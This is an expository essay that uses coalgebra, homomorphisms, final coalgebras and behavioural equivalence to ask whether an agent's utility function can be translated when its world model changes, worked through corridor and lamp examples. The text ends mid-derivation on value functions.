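# Can Category Theory Translate an Agent's Values When Its World Model Changes?

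## World models, goals and coalgebras

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it has replaced its model of the world but its goal still refers to the states of the old model. "Ontology" here means world model, which is the set of states the agent uses to describe the world, with rules for how the states change and what the agent observes in each. The goal is typically a utility function, which assigns every state a number, higher for states that serve the goal better. Once the agent stops using those states, the function has nothing to apply to. To act on its goal again, the agent needs a translation, meaning a utility function on the new model that is derived from the old function by some rule.

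Category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. One of its branches, coalgebra, defines when two states behave alike, and the same definition applies to a vending machine, a random process or a model of a building. An agent might therefore match the states of its old and new models by behaviour alone, and give each new state the utility of the old state it matches.

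### The crisis, and whether it happens

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc describes a programmer who writes an agent's goal by hand, assigning utilities to the states in the agent's ontology. The programmer has to understand the ontology to do this, which is no problem if the programmer designed it but may be a serious one if the agent learned it from experience. However, an agent that can never move beyond its original ontology is not very powerful. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and a utility function over it, and later upgrades to a new ontology.

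His example is an agent that was taught classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. This goal is easy to specify in the classical model, because utility depends on temperature, which depends on how the atoms in the region move. When the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and since they are not fundamental to the quantum picture, the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent then cannot evaluate any state of the world, even though it predicts the world better than before.

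This would not trouble a physicist, who knows how quantum descriptions give rise to temperature. But the agent's utility function contains no theory connecting the two descriptions. It only assigns numbers to classical arrangements of atoms. People may have more trouble when the goal is less like a thermostat's. Much of the discussion of this problem has taken place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Ontological Crisis* page describes a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives that came from that view of life have become obsolete, or even nonsense.

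An artificial agent might never get into this position, though. The same LessWrong page lists an informal typology of ontological crises that Stuart Armstrong posted in October 2011, and a commenter replying to Armstrong objected that the kind of agent under discussion could not have one. Suppose the agent has a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds that it holds before seeing any evidence, and a utility function that uses the prior's ontology. Evidence can only move probability among worlds the prior already contains, so the agent can never abandon its ontology. If the prior is too narrow, the agent grows more and more confused. If the prior is rich enough, the agent models its strange new observations inside the old ontology. In both cases the utility function still applies unchanged. The commenter contrasted this with de Blanc's agent, which explicitly shifts from one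 ontology to another.

The objection seems right for the agent it describes, but it doesn't solve the problem that makes the crisis worth worrying about. As the commenter conceded, a utility function written by human designers may no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended. Imagine a classical agent whose prior includes worlds with enormous classical computers in them. It could explain quantum experiments by supposing that such a computer simulates quantum mechanics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. Its goal about atoms would still be well defined, but it would now be about the atoms of that imagined machine.

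De Blanc's own plan for practical use has something of the same shape. He expects an agent to hold a probability distribution over many ontologies, while the programmer specifies utilities on one of them and an automatic procedure translates the utilities to all the others before anyone turns the agent on. An agent built like that never has a crisis while it runs. Somebody still has to supply the translation. So the word "crisis" may be too dramatic for some designs, but the question of what a goal written in one model means in another arises for all of them, either for the agent or for the people who build it. (Defining utility on the agent's percepts, which do not change with the model, would sidestep the question; de Blanc considers this and finds it unsatisfactory.)

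De Blanc's procedure searches numerically for a probabilistic map from the new model's states to the old model's states, then gives each new state its expected utility under that map. He tries it on a small model that is a very good example for learning coalgebra.

### A corridor as a coalgebra

An agent believes that it is standing in a corridor of four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. (In de Blanc's story the agent then discovers a fifth place.)

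Number the places 1 to 4 from the left. The table below contains everything the model has to offer, apart from the goal.

| Place | Output | After moving left | After moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | middle | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | middle | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | right end | 3 | 4 |

De Blanc writes the same information as matrices of zeros and ones. For instance, his matrix for moving left has a 1 in the first row of its first two columns, because moving left from place 1 or 2 leaves the agent at place 1.

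In the table, X = {1, 2, 3, 4} is the set of states, A = {left, right} is the set of actions, and O = {left end, middle, right end} is the set of outputs, or observables. In a theory of behaviour, we may directly compare only outputs. The numbers 1 to 4 are names for our convenience, and the agent does not see them.

Each row of the table consists of an output together with a next place for each action. Mathematicians write X^A for the set of all functions from A to X, so a choice of next place for each action is an element of X^A, and a whole row is an element of O × X^A, the set of pairs with an output first and such a function second. The row for place 2, for example, is the pair (middle, [left ↦ 1, right ↦ 3]). There are 3 × 4² = 48 possible rows. The corridor picks one of them for each of its four places, which makes the whole table a single function:

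γ : X → O × X^A

This is the corridor as a coalgebra. The general definition also needs a rule that turns any set of states X, finite or infinite, into another set. Here the rule is F(X) = O × X^A. If X is a set of five places, F(X) contains 3 × 5² = 75 possible rows.

F also acts on functions between sets of states. For example, suppose f sends places 1 and 2 to "west" and places 3 and 4 to "east". Applied to a row of the table, F(f) keeps the output and applies f to each next place, so (middle, [left ↦ 1, right ↦ 3]) becomes (middle, [left ↦ west, right ↦ east]). In symbols, F(f)(o, m) = (o, f ∘ m), where m maps each action to the next state and f ∘ m means "first m, then f".

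A recipe of this sort is a functor if it obeys two laws. First, if id is the function that sends every state to itself, F(id) must also be an identity function. Second, renaming states by f and then by g must give the same result as renaming them once by g ∘ f, so F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). The corridor's F obeys both laws because id ∘ m = m and (g ∘ f) ∘ m = g ∘ (f ∘ m).

The functor laws exclude a great deal. *Kleene Algebra* (Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker, 2025), a set of lecture notes with a chapter on coalgebra, gives an example of a construction that breaks them. Let F(X) be a one-element set if X is the set of even numbers, and X itself otherwise. Doubling maps the natural numbers to the even numbers and halving maps them back, so doubling followed by halving is the identity. The laws then require F of this combination to be the identity on the natural numbers. But F of the combination passes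 through a one-element set, so it must be constant, however F is defined on functions. A functor therefore cannot treat two sets of the same size differently because of what their members are, and a state in this mathematics has no character beyond its place in the structure.

For a functor F, an F-coalgebra is a set X together with a function X → F(X). The functor fixes the type of system, meaning what a single step of behaviour can look like, and the function describes one particular system of that type. Kurz (2006), in *Coalgebras and Their Logics*, tabulates several types. If F(X) is C × X, each state emits one element of C and passes to one next state, so the systems generate endless streams. If F(X) is the set of all subsets of X, each state has a set of possible successors. The corridor's type is B × X^A, with inputs A and outputs B, and *Coalgebraic Tools for Bisimilarity and Decorated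 Trace Semantics* (2015) lists coalgebras of this type as Moore automata. Kurz traces the idea of systems as coalgebras to Peter Aczel. Rutten (2000) developed it into a general theory, universal coalgebra, whose theorems hold for many types of system.

De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensor and motor symbols are fixed properties of its embodiment, and does not consider models with different ones. In coalgebraic terms, he keeps O and A constant, so the old and new models have the same type. Everything in the next two subsections depends on this assumption.

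### Maps that preserve behaviour

Suppose there are two systems of type F, a set X with γ : X → F(X) and a set Y with δ : Y → F(Y). A function f from X to Y is a homomorphism if δ ∘ f = F(f) ∘ γ. As a picture, the condition is that both routes from the top left to the bottom right of this square give the same result, in which case the square commutes:

```
              f
      X ------------> Y
      |               |
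    γ |               | δ
      v               v
     F(X) ---------> F(Y)
             F(f)
```

The route across and then down takes a state x to its counterpart f(x) in the other system, then gives what f(x) does in one step. The route down and then across gives what x does in one step, with each next state replaced by its counterpart. For the corridor's type, the two routes agree exactly when x and f(x) show the same output and, for each action, f maps x's next state to f(x)'s next state.

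For example, suppose the corridor system also includes a lamp in another building, which the agent cannot see and which switches between on and off every time the agent acts. The new system has eight states, such as (2, on) and (3, off). Let f drop the lamp's state, so that f(2, on) = 2. From (2, on) the one-step behaviour is (middle, [left ↦ (1, off), right ↦ (3, off)]). Applying f to the next states gives (middle, [left ↦ 1, right ↦ 3]), which is the corridor's row for place 2. The same check works for the other seven states because the lamp affects neither the output nor the place, so f is a homomorphism.

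Merging the two places in the corridor that look alike does not give a coalgebra homomorphism. The merging function sends place 1 to a state "l", places 2 and 3 to a single state "m", and place 4 to "r". It can preserve outputs, because places 2 and 3 give the same output. But moving left from place 2 leads to place 1, so moving left from m must lead to l. Moving left from place 3 leads to place 2, so moving left from m must also lead to m. No choice of transitions for the three-state system satisfies both requirements.

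### When two states behave the same

Two states x and y, possibly from different systems of the same type, are behaviourally equivalent if there are homomorphisms f from x's system and g from y's system into some system Z of that type such that f(x) = g(y). Kurz gives this definition in a footnote and says it is equivalent to a more abstract one. In the lamp example, (2, on) and (2, off) are behaviourally equivalent because the homomorphism that forgets the lamp sends both to place 2.

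An example from Kappé and colleagues shows why the definition uses a third system. Their machines have a single button and no display, and might blow up when someone presses the button. One machine has two states, and the button alternates between them. Another has three states, and the button cycles through them. Neither ever blows up, so every state in either machine behaves like every other. Yet there is no homomorphism between the two machines in either direction. Two presses return the first machine to its starting state, so a homomorphism to the second would require two presses to do the same there, but the second returns only after a multiple of three presses. The reverse direction fails for a similar reason. Both machines do have a homomorphism to a one-state machine whose button changes nothing, and this is enough to make their states equivalent.

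Computer scientists often use a different notion, bisimulation. For systems of the corridor's type, a bisimulation is a relation between states such that, whenever it relates x to y, the two have the same output and, for each action, their next states are also related. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. For these systems, bisimilarity is equivalent to behavioural equivalence. To prove that behaviourally equivalent states are bisimilar, let f and g be homomorphisms into Z, and relate x to y whenever f(x) = g(y). Then x and y have the same output because f and g preserve outputs, and their next states under any action are related because f and g preserve transitions. So the relation is a bisimulation.

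In general, the notions can differ. *Relating Coalgebraic Notions of Bisimulation* (Staton, 2011) compares four proposed definitions of bisimulation for coalgebras. These coincide for ordinary labelled transition systems, but elsewhere only under certain conditions. Kappé and colleagues prove that bisimilar states are behaviourally equivalent for every functor with a final coalgebra (explained below), and that the converse holds for a class of functors that includes every type needed here.

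Staton also describes a procedure for finding the largest bisimulation. For the corridor, it starts with all sixteen ordered pairs of places and removes those whose outputs differ. Six pairs remain: each place with itself, and places 2 and 3 with each other in either order. The next step removes any pair that an action takes to a pair already removed. Moving left from places 2 and 3 leads to places 1 and 2, whose outputs differ, so this step removes both pairs that relate 2 and 3. Only the four pairs of a place with itself remain, and another round removes nothing, so no two different places in the corridor are bisimilar.

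Equivalently, for any two places, there is a sequence of moves after which the agent would see different things depending on where it started.

| Places | Moves that tell them apart | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | none needed | left end / middle |
| 1 and 3 | none needed | left end / middle |
| 1 and 4 | none needed | left end / right end |
| 2 and 4 | none needed | middle / right end |
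| 3 and 4 | none needed | middle / right end |
| 2 and 3 | left | left end / middle |

A homomorphism preserves the current output and commutes with every action, so by induction it preserves the output after any sequence of actions. If some sequence leads from x and y to different outputs, no pair of homomorphisms into a third system can send x and y to the same state.

### The system of all behaviours

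These sequences suggest describing a state by the complete list of what the agent would see after every possible sequence of moves. Write A* for the set of all finite sequences of actions, including the empty sequence ε. The behaviour of a state x is then a function from A* to O, and a recursive formula computes it. In the notation of *Trace semantics via determinization for probabilistic transition systems* (2018), with o(x) for the output of x and t_a(x) for the state that action a leads to:

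[x](ε) = o(x)

[x](aw) = [t_a(x)](w)

In words, the behaviour of x on the empty sequence is its present output, and its behaviour on a sequence that begins with a is the behaviour, on the rest of the sequence, of the state that a leads to. The first few values for the corridor are these:

| Place | ε | left | right | left, left | right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | left end | middle | left end | middle |
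| 2 | middle | left end | middle | left end | right end |
| 3 | middle | middle | right end | left end | right end |
| 4 | right end | middle | right end | middle | right end |

Behaviours in this sense can themselves be the states of a system. Let O^(A*) be the set of all functions φ from A* to O, including those that no corridor could produce. The output of φ is φ(ε), and the action a leads from φ to the function that sends each sequence w to φ(aw), which is the behaviour that remains after a. This gives a coalgebra of the corridor's type, and every coalgebra of that type has exactly one homomorphism into it. At least one exists because the map from each state to its behaviour preserves outputs and transitions, as the recursive formula shows. There is at most one because any homomorphism into O^(A*) must satisfy the formula's two equations, which determine the function it assigns to each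 state, first on the empty sequence, then on sequences of length one, and so on.

A coalgebra with this property is the final coalgebra of its type. Two states are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their unique homomorphisms send them to the same state of the final coalgebra, which therefore has exactly one state for each possible behaviour. Kappé and colleagues prove that a type has at most one final coalgebra, up to renaming of states. For the machines that may blow up, the final coalgebra consists of the natural numbers together with ∞, and a state's behaviour is the number of presses it can take before the explosion. If a machine of the corridor's type has only two outputs, "accept" and "reject", a behaviour amounts to a set of accepted input sequences, which automata theorists call a language. *Matching-Logic-Based Understanding of Polynomial Functors and their Initial/Final Models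 Revisited* (2026) identifies the final coalgebra in that case as a system with exactly one state for each language.

The final coalgebra for the corridor's type is infinite because A* is infinite. One can approximate it in stages by counting the behaviours an observer could distinguish with a limited number of moves. With no moves there are 3, one for each output. With at most one move there are 3 × 3² = 27, because a behaviour then consists of a present output and one further output for each of the two actions. With at most two moves there are 3 × 27² = 2,187. The corridor's four places show three distinct behaviours with no moves and four with at most one, so allowing more moves distinguishes nothing further.

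Some types have no final coalgebra. If a one-step behaviour can be any subset of X, a final coalgebra would require a set in one-to-one correspondence with the set of its own subsets, and Cantor proved that no such set exists. The usual remedy is to limit how many states a single step can involve. *Systematic Construction of Temporal Logics for Dynamical Systems via Coalgebra* (Trancón y Widemann, 2018) states the standard theorem that every finitary functor has a final coalgebra, where finitary means roughly that each one-step behaviour involves only finitely many states. The corridor meets this condition because each row of its table involves at most two states.

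When transitions are probabilistic, each action leads to a probability distribution over next states. Two states are then behaviourally equivalent when their outputs agree and, for each action, they have the same total probability of landing in each class of equivalent states. The probabilities are summed because the functor acts on a map between state sets by adding up the probabilities of all the states that the map sends to the same state. If the unseen lamp switched at random, so that moving right from (2, on) led to (3, on) or (3, off) with probability one half each, then forgetting the lamp would add the halves together and give place 3 with certainty, as before. De Blanc's models allow both transitions and outputs to be probabilistic, though in his corridor every probability is 0 or 1.

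The same definitions cover the decision problems of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. These problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes earlier work that writes such a process as a coalgebra S → ℝ × (ΔS)^A, where a real-valued reward replaces the output and ΔS is the set of probability distributions over states. *Universal Decision Learners* (2026) notes that two states may have the same value under the best policy but different rewards or transition probabilities, so equal value does not imply equal behaviour.

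### Changing the type

Homomorphisms compare systems of one type. To compare systems of different types, one needs a way to turn the one-step behaviours of a type F into those of another type G, and it has to work uniformly for every set of states. Such a thing is a natural transformation: a function λ_X : F(X) → G(X) for each set X, such that for every function f : X → Y,

G(f) ∘ λ_X = λ_Y ∘ F(f)

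This is another commuting square. Converting a one-step behaviour and then renaming its states must give the same result as renaming the states first and then converting the behaviour.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has a cruder sensor, which shows "end" at both ends and "middle" elsewhere. The conversion changes only the output of a row, and renaming changes only the next states, so the order of the two operations makes no difference and the condition holds. The condition fails for a rule on the set {1, 2, 3, 4} that changes the output of a row to "right end" whenever moving right leads to place 4, and otherwise does nothing. Applying this rule to (middle, [left ↦ 2, right ↦ 4]) and then swapping the names of places 3 and 4 gives the output "right end". If the names are swapped first, moving right leads to place 3, so the rule leaves the output at "middle". The rule is not natural because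 it depends on which state is named 4.

A natural transformation λ from F to G turns each coalgebra γ : X → F(X) into a coalgebra λ_X ∘ γ of type G on the same states. Placing the naturality square under the homomorphism square shows that every homomorphism between systems of type F remains a homomorphism after the conversion, so behaviourally equivalent states stay equivalent. States that were not equivalent can also become equivalent. For example, a conversion that replaces all three outputs with a single blank makes all the places in the corridor equivalent. The crude sensor keeps the four places distinguishable by their behaviour. For instance, a move left from place 1 leaves the agent at an end, but a move left from place 4 does not.

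Naturality also ensures that a logic's formulas depend only on a system's behaviour. Kurz studies modal logics, whose formulas describe states partly by what holds after a transition. For the corridor, such a logic might include the operator "after a move right, it is true that". A rule defines the operator's meaning by mapping each set of states P to the set of one-step behaviours whose right-hand successor lies in P. If P contains only place 4, the formula is true only at places 3 and 4. Kurz requires such rules to be natural transformations and shows that the resulting formulas never distinguish behaviourally equivalent states. In the corridor with the lamp, no such formula is true at (2, on) and false at (2, off).

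## The argument that behaviour settles the translation

Behavioural equivalence compares the states of different systems regardless of what the states are called. An agent in an ontological crisis needs such a comparison because its old and new models may share no terms. This suggests an argument that the agent can translate its goal without further help from its designers.

### The argument in five steps

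Let X be the states of the old model, U : X → ℝ the utility function on them, and Y the states of the new model. As before, [x] is the behaviour of a state x, which is its image in the final coalgebra.

1. The old and new models are coalgebras of one type F, and F has a final coalgebra.
2. States with the same behaviour deserve the same utility, whether they belong to one model or to two.
3. Each model has exactly one homomorphism into the final coalgebra, so nobody has to choose how to match the states of one model with those of the other.
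4. The old utility is therefore a function on behaviours: there is a function V such that U(x) = V([x]) for every old state x.
5. Each new state y inherits the utility V([y]).

The conclusion is that, given U, the two models alone determine the translation.

Only premises 1 and 2 are assumptions. Premise 3 is a theorem about types that have a final coalgebra, and step 4 follows from premises 2 and 3. The value V(b) of a behaviour b is U(x) for any old state x with [x] = b, since all such states have the same utility by premise 2. Step 5 follows only in part, because V is defined only at behaviours that some old state shows, so a new state with any other behaviour inherits no utility.

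Suppose the old model is the corridor with the unseen lamp. The goal gives utility 1 to (4, on) and (4, off) and 0 to the other six states. The agent then comes to believe there is no lamp. The other building contains a dial with three positions, a, b and c, which advances one position each time the agent acts. The new model has twelve states.

As with the two-state and three-state button machines, there is no homomorphism between these models in either direction, because the lamp repeats every two actions and the dial every three. But both models map to the final coalgebra, where their twenty states map to four behaviours, those of places 1 to 4. The states (4, on), (4, off), (4, a), (4, b) and (4, c) all map to the behaviour of place 4. V is 1 there, so the three new states at place 4 get utility 1 and the other nine new states get 0.

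Suppose the goal had been to stand at the right end while the lamp is on. U would give 1 to (4, on) and 0 to (4, off), even though the two behave alike. No function V fits this U, so the argument fails at step 4.

### Where the parts come from

This argument is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom uses it to translate a goal. Erik Jenner's post *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* proposes that an abstraction is a homomorphism from a detailed system to a simpler model, and that the functor describes the task one cares about. In one of Jenner's examples, image classification, F(X) is the same set of labels for every X. A coalgebra is then a function that labels each image, and a homomorphism has to preserve labels. The final coalgebra of this type is the set of labels itself, so two images "behave the same" when they have the same label. If an agent's models were of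 this type, premise 2 would let it care only about labels.

Jenner is cautious about the proposal, seeing no "strong a priori justification" for it. Its main attraction is that many examples work out, including some that Jenner found only by plugging in new functors. A good abstraction that did not fit would be a serious problem. Jenner also notes that homomorphisms give only an incomplete notion of a good abstraction for an agent in a random environment, because they leave its goals out. The proposal thus supports premise 1 and the use of homomorphisms in premise 3, but gives no reason to believe premise 2. (Jenner has drawn similar diagrams for translating between an AI's model and a human's, where much depends on which maps one allows.)

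The importance of the final coalgebra is clearest in *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (Mahadevan, 2025), which aims to extend reinforcement learning from decision processes to coalgebras of any type. The central problem in reinforcement learning is usually to find a value function, which gives each state the total reward an agent can expect from there, with later rewards counted less. Mahadevan recasts this as finding a final coalgebra. When the system is a finite automaton, a learner sees examples of what the automaton does and tries to find the smallest equivalent machine, so it does not need to learn differences that never show up in behaviour.

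However, Mahadevan also uses "final coalgebra" in a second sense, which doesn't help here. The final coalgebra in premise 3 depends only on the type of system. A value function depends on the rewards of one particular decision process, and Mahadevan regards it as final in a category built from that process. To construct this category, an agent must already know its rewards in the new model, which are what the translation was supposed to provide.

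Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to premise 1. They describe coalgebras as a uniform language for systems and their behaviour, and use it to separate an environment from the agent acting in it. The environment takes in actions and gives out observations, and its type does not specify what counts as doing well. They think the discount factor, for example, belongs on the agent's side. They also show that a standard kind of state abstraction in reinforcement learning is exactly a coalgebra homomorphism, and prove theorems about what such a map carries from one system to another. In their setting someone compresses a known environment, so the map from old states to new ones comes with the compression, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis has two models and no map between them.

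### The case for the argument

None of these authors argues for premise 2, but there are good reasons to accept it. If two states behave alike, no sequence of actions will give the agent evidence that distinguishes them, so a goal that ranks one above the other depends on something the agent cannot check. For some goals, the premise can be proved. Suppose the agent's reward depends only on the current output, it chooses actions based on outputs, and it values a state by the discounted sum of the rewards it expects. Behaviourally equivalent states then produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so they have the same value.

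But a utility function on behaviours is a utility function on possible percepts, an idea that de Blanc found unsatisfactory. Premise 2 is milder than the crudest version of that idea, because it takes into account everything the agent could see as well as what it does see. It still excludes the goal about the lamp, even though that goal could affect what the agent does. An agent that entered the corridor knowing that the lamp was on could keep track of it by counting its own moves and choose when to stop accordingly, though it could never find out if it was wrong about the lamp.

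If we grant premise 2, the translation has three attractive properties. The first is that renaming states doesn't change their utilities. Suppose a one-to-one function σ renames the states of Y, mapping them onto a new set Y′, and the transitions are carried along. Then σ is a homomorphism. Composing it with the homomorphism from Y′ into the final coalgebra gives a homomorphism from Y into the final coalgebra, and there is only one of those. So [σ(y)] = [y], and σ(y) has the same utility as y.

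The translation is also unique, which is not true of every formal way to relate two models. In slides on "generalised models", Armstrong joins the possible environments of one model to those of another by a relation r, under which a set of environments in one model can't be more probable than the set it is related to in the other. Suppose the old model has two environments, heads and tails, the new model has up and down, and each has probability one half within its model. Pairing heads with up satisfies the condition, and so does pairing heads with down, so the probabilities alone don't determine which of the two a goal of getting heads should become. The coalgebraic argument avoids this by assuming more. Premise 1 gives the two models the same set of outputs, so if heads and up both show the agent a face, say, and tails and down both show it an eagle, there is only one way to match them.

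Uniqueness matters more when the agent changes its model repeatedly. If it goes from X to Y and later from Y to a third model, each state of the third model gets the same utility that a direct translation from X would have given it, as long as that state's behaviour occurs in all three models. So the order of the agent's discoveries does not make its goal drift.

The other advantage is that one definition of "same behaviour" covers systems that people usually study with separate tools. The table gives four such systems, two of them as Sokolova (2026) writes them in *Coalgebra Mini Course*. ΔX is the set of probability distributions on X, PX is the set of subsets of X, and "+ 1" adds one more possibility, here that the system halts.

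| System | One-step behaviours | When two states behave the same |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton with outputs, such as the corridor | O × X^A | Their outputs agree and each action takes them to equivalent states |
| Markov chain that can halt | ΔX + 1 | Both halt, or both have the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states |
| Decision process | O × (ΔX)^A | Their outputs agree and, for each action, the probabilities of moving into each class agree |
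| Nondeterministic automaton | {yes, no} × (PX)^A | Both accept or neither does, and each input can take them into the same classes |

The functor supplies the notion of equivalence for each row. For probabilistic systems, the survey *Probabilistic systems coalgebraically* (2011) remarks that behavioural equivalence may be more convenient to work with than bisimilarity, which is some reason to rely on it here.

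The functor can also supply a useless notion of behaviour, though. Mahadevan's list of types includes Markov chains as coalgebras of type Δ, with no outputs and no halting. A set with one member has only one probability distribution, so the final coalgebra of this type has a single state. All states of all such chains therefore behave alike, so premise 2 allows only constant utility functions.

### Types without a final coalgebra

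The last row of the table poses a purely mathematical problem because it allows arbitrary sets of successors, and such types have no final coalgebra. The proof of this relies on Lambek's lemma that the states of a final coalgebra correspond one to one with its one-step behaviours. Rutten proves the lemma as follows. Let ζ : Z → F(Z) be a final coalgebra. F(Z) is also a coalgebra, with structure map F(ζ), so there is a homomorphism f : F(Z) → Z. Since ζ is a homomorphism too, f ∘ ζ is a homomorphism from Z to itself, and by uniqueness it must be the identity. Then ζ ∘ f = F(f) ∘ F(ζ) = F(f ∘ ζ), which is the identity on F(Z). So ζ is a one-to-one correspondence between Z and F(Z).

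Rutten also describes a construction that puts all the systems of any given type side by side and merges the states that behave alike. The result would be final, but there are too many systems to form a set. Gumm and Schröder, in *Coalgebras of Bounded Type*, call a functor bounded if there is some set M such that every state of every system lies in a subsystem with at most as many states as M has members. For a bounded functor, the construction needs only systems of at most that size, and these do form a set, up to renaming of states. The corridor's type is bounded because a state and everything the agent can reach from it make up a subsystem, which has no more states than there are finite sequences of actions.

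Gumm and Schröder prove that a functor F is bounded exactly when, for some sets C and M, there is a natural transformation from C × X^M to F(X) that reaches every element of F(X). C × X^M is the corridor's type, with C as outputs and M as actions, so every system of a bounded type can be obtained from an automaton by discarding some of its detail. For example, a system in which each state has a finite set of successors comes from an automaton with the natural numbers as both outputs and actions. The conversion turns a row with output n into the set of states that actions 0 to n − 1 lead to. Every finite set of states comes from some row, including the empty set, which comes from n = 0. A similar conversion works for probability distributions on finitely many states, with a list of probabilities as the output.

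Sums, products and compositions of bounded functors are also bounded. So if there are finitely many successors and each random step has finitely many outcomes, every row of the table has a final coalgebra.

An agent whose model needs unlimited sets of successors can still compare two particular models, X and Y. Gumm and Schröder note that any two coalgebras of a type have a sum, which places them side by side, and that every coalgebra has a smallest homomorphic image. The smallest homomorphic image of the sum of X and Y is a system in which two states merge exactly when they are behaviourally equivalent, and X and Y each have exactly one homomorphism into it. The argument can therefore work without a final coalgebra, but then no single system serves for all the models the agent might adopt later.

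### Where the argument can fail

The serious objections concern choices made before the mathematics starts. One is that premise 1 assumes a shared type with no account of where it comes from. Jenner's functor describes the task, but someone has to decide what the task is. The premise can fail even for an ordinary Markov decision process, where, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the outputs can be the states themselves, together with rewards. In that case, an agent that replaces its states also replaces its outputs, so its old and new models no longer have the same type.

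An objection to premise 2 is that whoever picks the outputs decides which differences the goal may depend on. The goal excludes the lamp only because the agent has no sensor for it.

Premise 3 is a theorem about one type of homomorphism, but other types of map could be used. Mahadevan (2026), in *Rethinking AI*, arranges decision processes in a category whose arrows can simplify actions and rewards as well as states. Mahadevan (2024), in *Universal Imitation Games*, describes the arrows of a category as "measurement probes" that we define when we choose the category. There may be exactly one map of the permitted type but several of another type, each giving a different translation.

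Step 5 fails when the new model contains behaviours that the old one lacked, as when the corridor turns out to have a fifth place. A defender of the argument can accept that premises 1 to 3 all depend on prior choices, but reply that the world determines those choices, because some ways of dividing it up are better than others regardless of the observer.

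## What a homomorphism carries from one model to another

Once the type of system, its outputs and the permitted maps are fixed, one can prove which goals carry over from one model to another without further choices. Whether a goal carries over depends on whether it distinguishes states that behave alike, and on whether the new model is more or less detailed than the old one.

### Goals that depend only on behaviour

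Step 4 of the argument needs a function V on behaviours such that U(x) = V([x]) for every old state x. Such a V exists exactly when U gives behaviourally equivalent states the same utility.

If V exists and [x] = [x′], then U(x) = V([x]) = V([x′]) = U(x′), so U gives equivalent states the same value. Conversely, if U gives equivalent states the same value, we can use the earlier rule, which sets V(b) to U(x) for any old state x with behaviour b. Every choice of x gives the same number, so V is well defined and U(x) = V([x]) for every x.

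This condition excludes most goals. The corridor with the unseen lamp has eight states and four behaviours. If every utility is 0 or 1, there are 2⁸ = 256 utility functions on the states, and only 2⁴ = 16 are functions of behaviour. To test a utility function on a finite model, one can merge all equivalent states. The function fails if any merged group contains states with different utilities. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) covers algorithms for this merging. It also states that, under mild conditions, the merged system is the image of the original in the final coalgebra, so one can find this image without constructing the final coalgebra.

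The same condition determines whether the choice of homomorphism matters. Suppose f and g are both homomorphisms from the new model to the old one. Homomorphisms preserve behaviour, so f(y) and g(y) both behave like y. If U is a function of behaviour, then U(f(y)) = U(g(y)), and the agent can use either map.

If U is not a function of behaviour, the choice of homomorphism can matter. Suppose the old and new models are both the corridor with the lamp. The identity map is a homomorphism, and so is the map that swaps on and off, because the lamp alternates in the same way from either state. If the goal is to stand at the right end while the lamp is on, the identity map gives utility 1 to (4, on), while the swap gives it to (4, off).

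For systems of the corridor's type, such a conflict exists whenever U gives different utilities to two equivalent states x and x′. The new model can be the set of all pairs of equivalent states, with both members of a pair moving at once. Mapping each pair to its first member is a homomorphism into the old model, and so is mapping each pair to its second member, but the two homomorphisms give the pair (x, x′) different utilities. So U is a function of behaviour exactly when the choice of homomorphism never affects the translation.

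### A lamp that turns out to have colours

If f is a function from new states to old states, the pullback of U along f is the function U ∘ f, which gives each new state y the utility of f(y). This definition works for any function f, but a homomorphism is useful because it also preserves the long-run values of actions, which agents usually use to choose what to do.

Consider a different lamp, one that the agent can see. In the old model it has two states, off and on, with outputs dark and light. Pressing the switch changes the state and waiting leaves it alone. The agent collects utility 1 at each step when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, with a discount factor of c = 0.9, so a unit of utility one step later counts 0.9 as much. The value v of always pressing satisfies

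v(on) = 1 + 0.9 v(off)

v(off) = 0.9 v(on)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(on) = 1 + 0.81 v(on). So v(on) = 1/0.19, about 5.26, and v(off) is about 4.74.

The agent then learns that the lamp can shine in two colours, although its sensor still shows only dark or light.

| New state | Output | After pressing | After waiting | Old state it maps to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | dark | on-red or on-blue, probability ½ each | off | off |
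| on-red | light | off | on-red | on |
| on-blue | light | off | on-blue | on |

The map in the last column is a homomorphism. It preserves outputs, and the only row that needs a second look is the first, where the two halves add up to certainty of "on". Pullback gives utility 1 to on-red and on-blue and 0 to off. For always pressing, the new equations are

v(on-red) = v(on-blue) = 1 + 0.9 v(off)

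v(off) = 0.9 × (½ v(on-red) + ½ v(on-blue))

Since the two colours have the same value, these reduce to the old equations, and the values are again 5.26 and 4.74.

Suppose the agent had instead discovered that the switch sticks, so that pressing it while the lamp is on does nothing. Matching off with off and on with on still preserves outputs, and pullback still gives utilities 0 and 1. But always pressing is now worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from on and 9 from off. The goal translates sensibly here, but the agent's old value estimates are wrong and it has to plan again.

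### Why values agree

The agreement for the coloured lamp follows from a general argument. Let f be a homomorphism from Y to X, and let the agent choose its actions by looking at outputs. Since y and f(y) show the same output, the agent does the same thing in both. For any function w on X, let E_X w be the function that gives each state the expected value of w one step later, and define E_Y likewise. The value function of U in X is the solution of

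v = U + c E_X v

Composing both sides with f gives v ∘ f = U ∘ f + c (E_X v) ∘ f. Because f is a homomorphism, the probability of moving from f(y) to x′ is the total probability of moving from y to states that f sends to x′. Hence (E_X v) ∘ f = E_Y(v ∘ f), and

v ∘ f = U ∘ f + c E_Y(v ∘ f)

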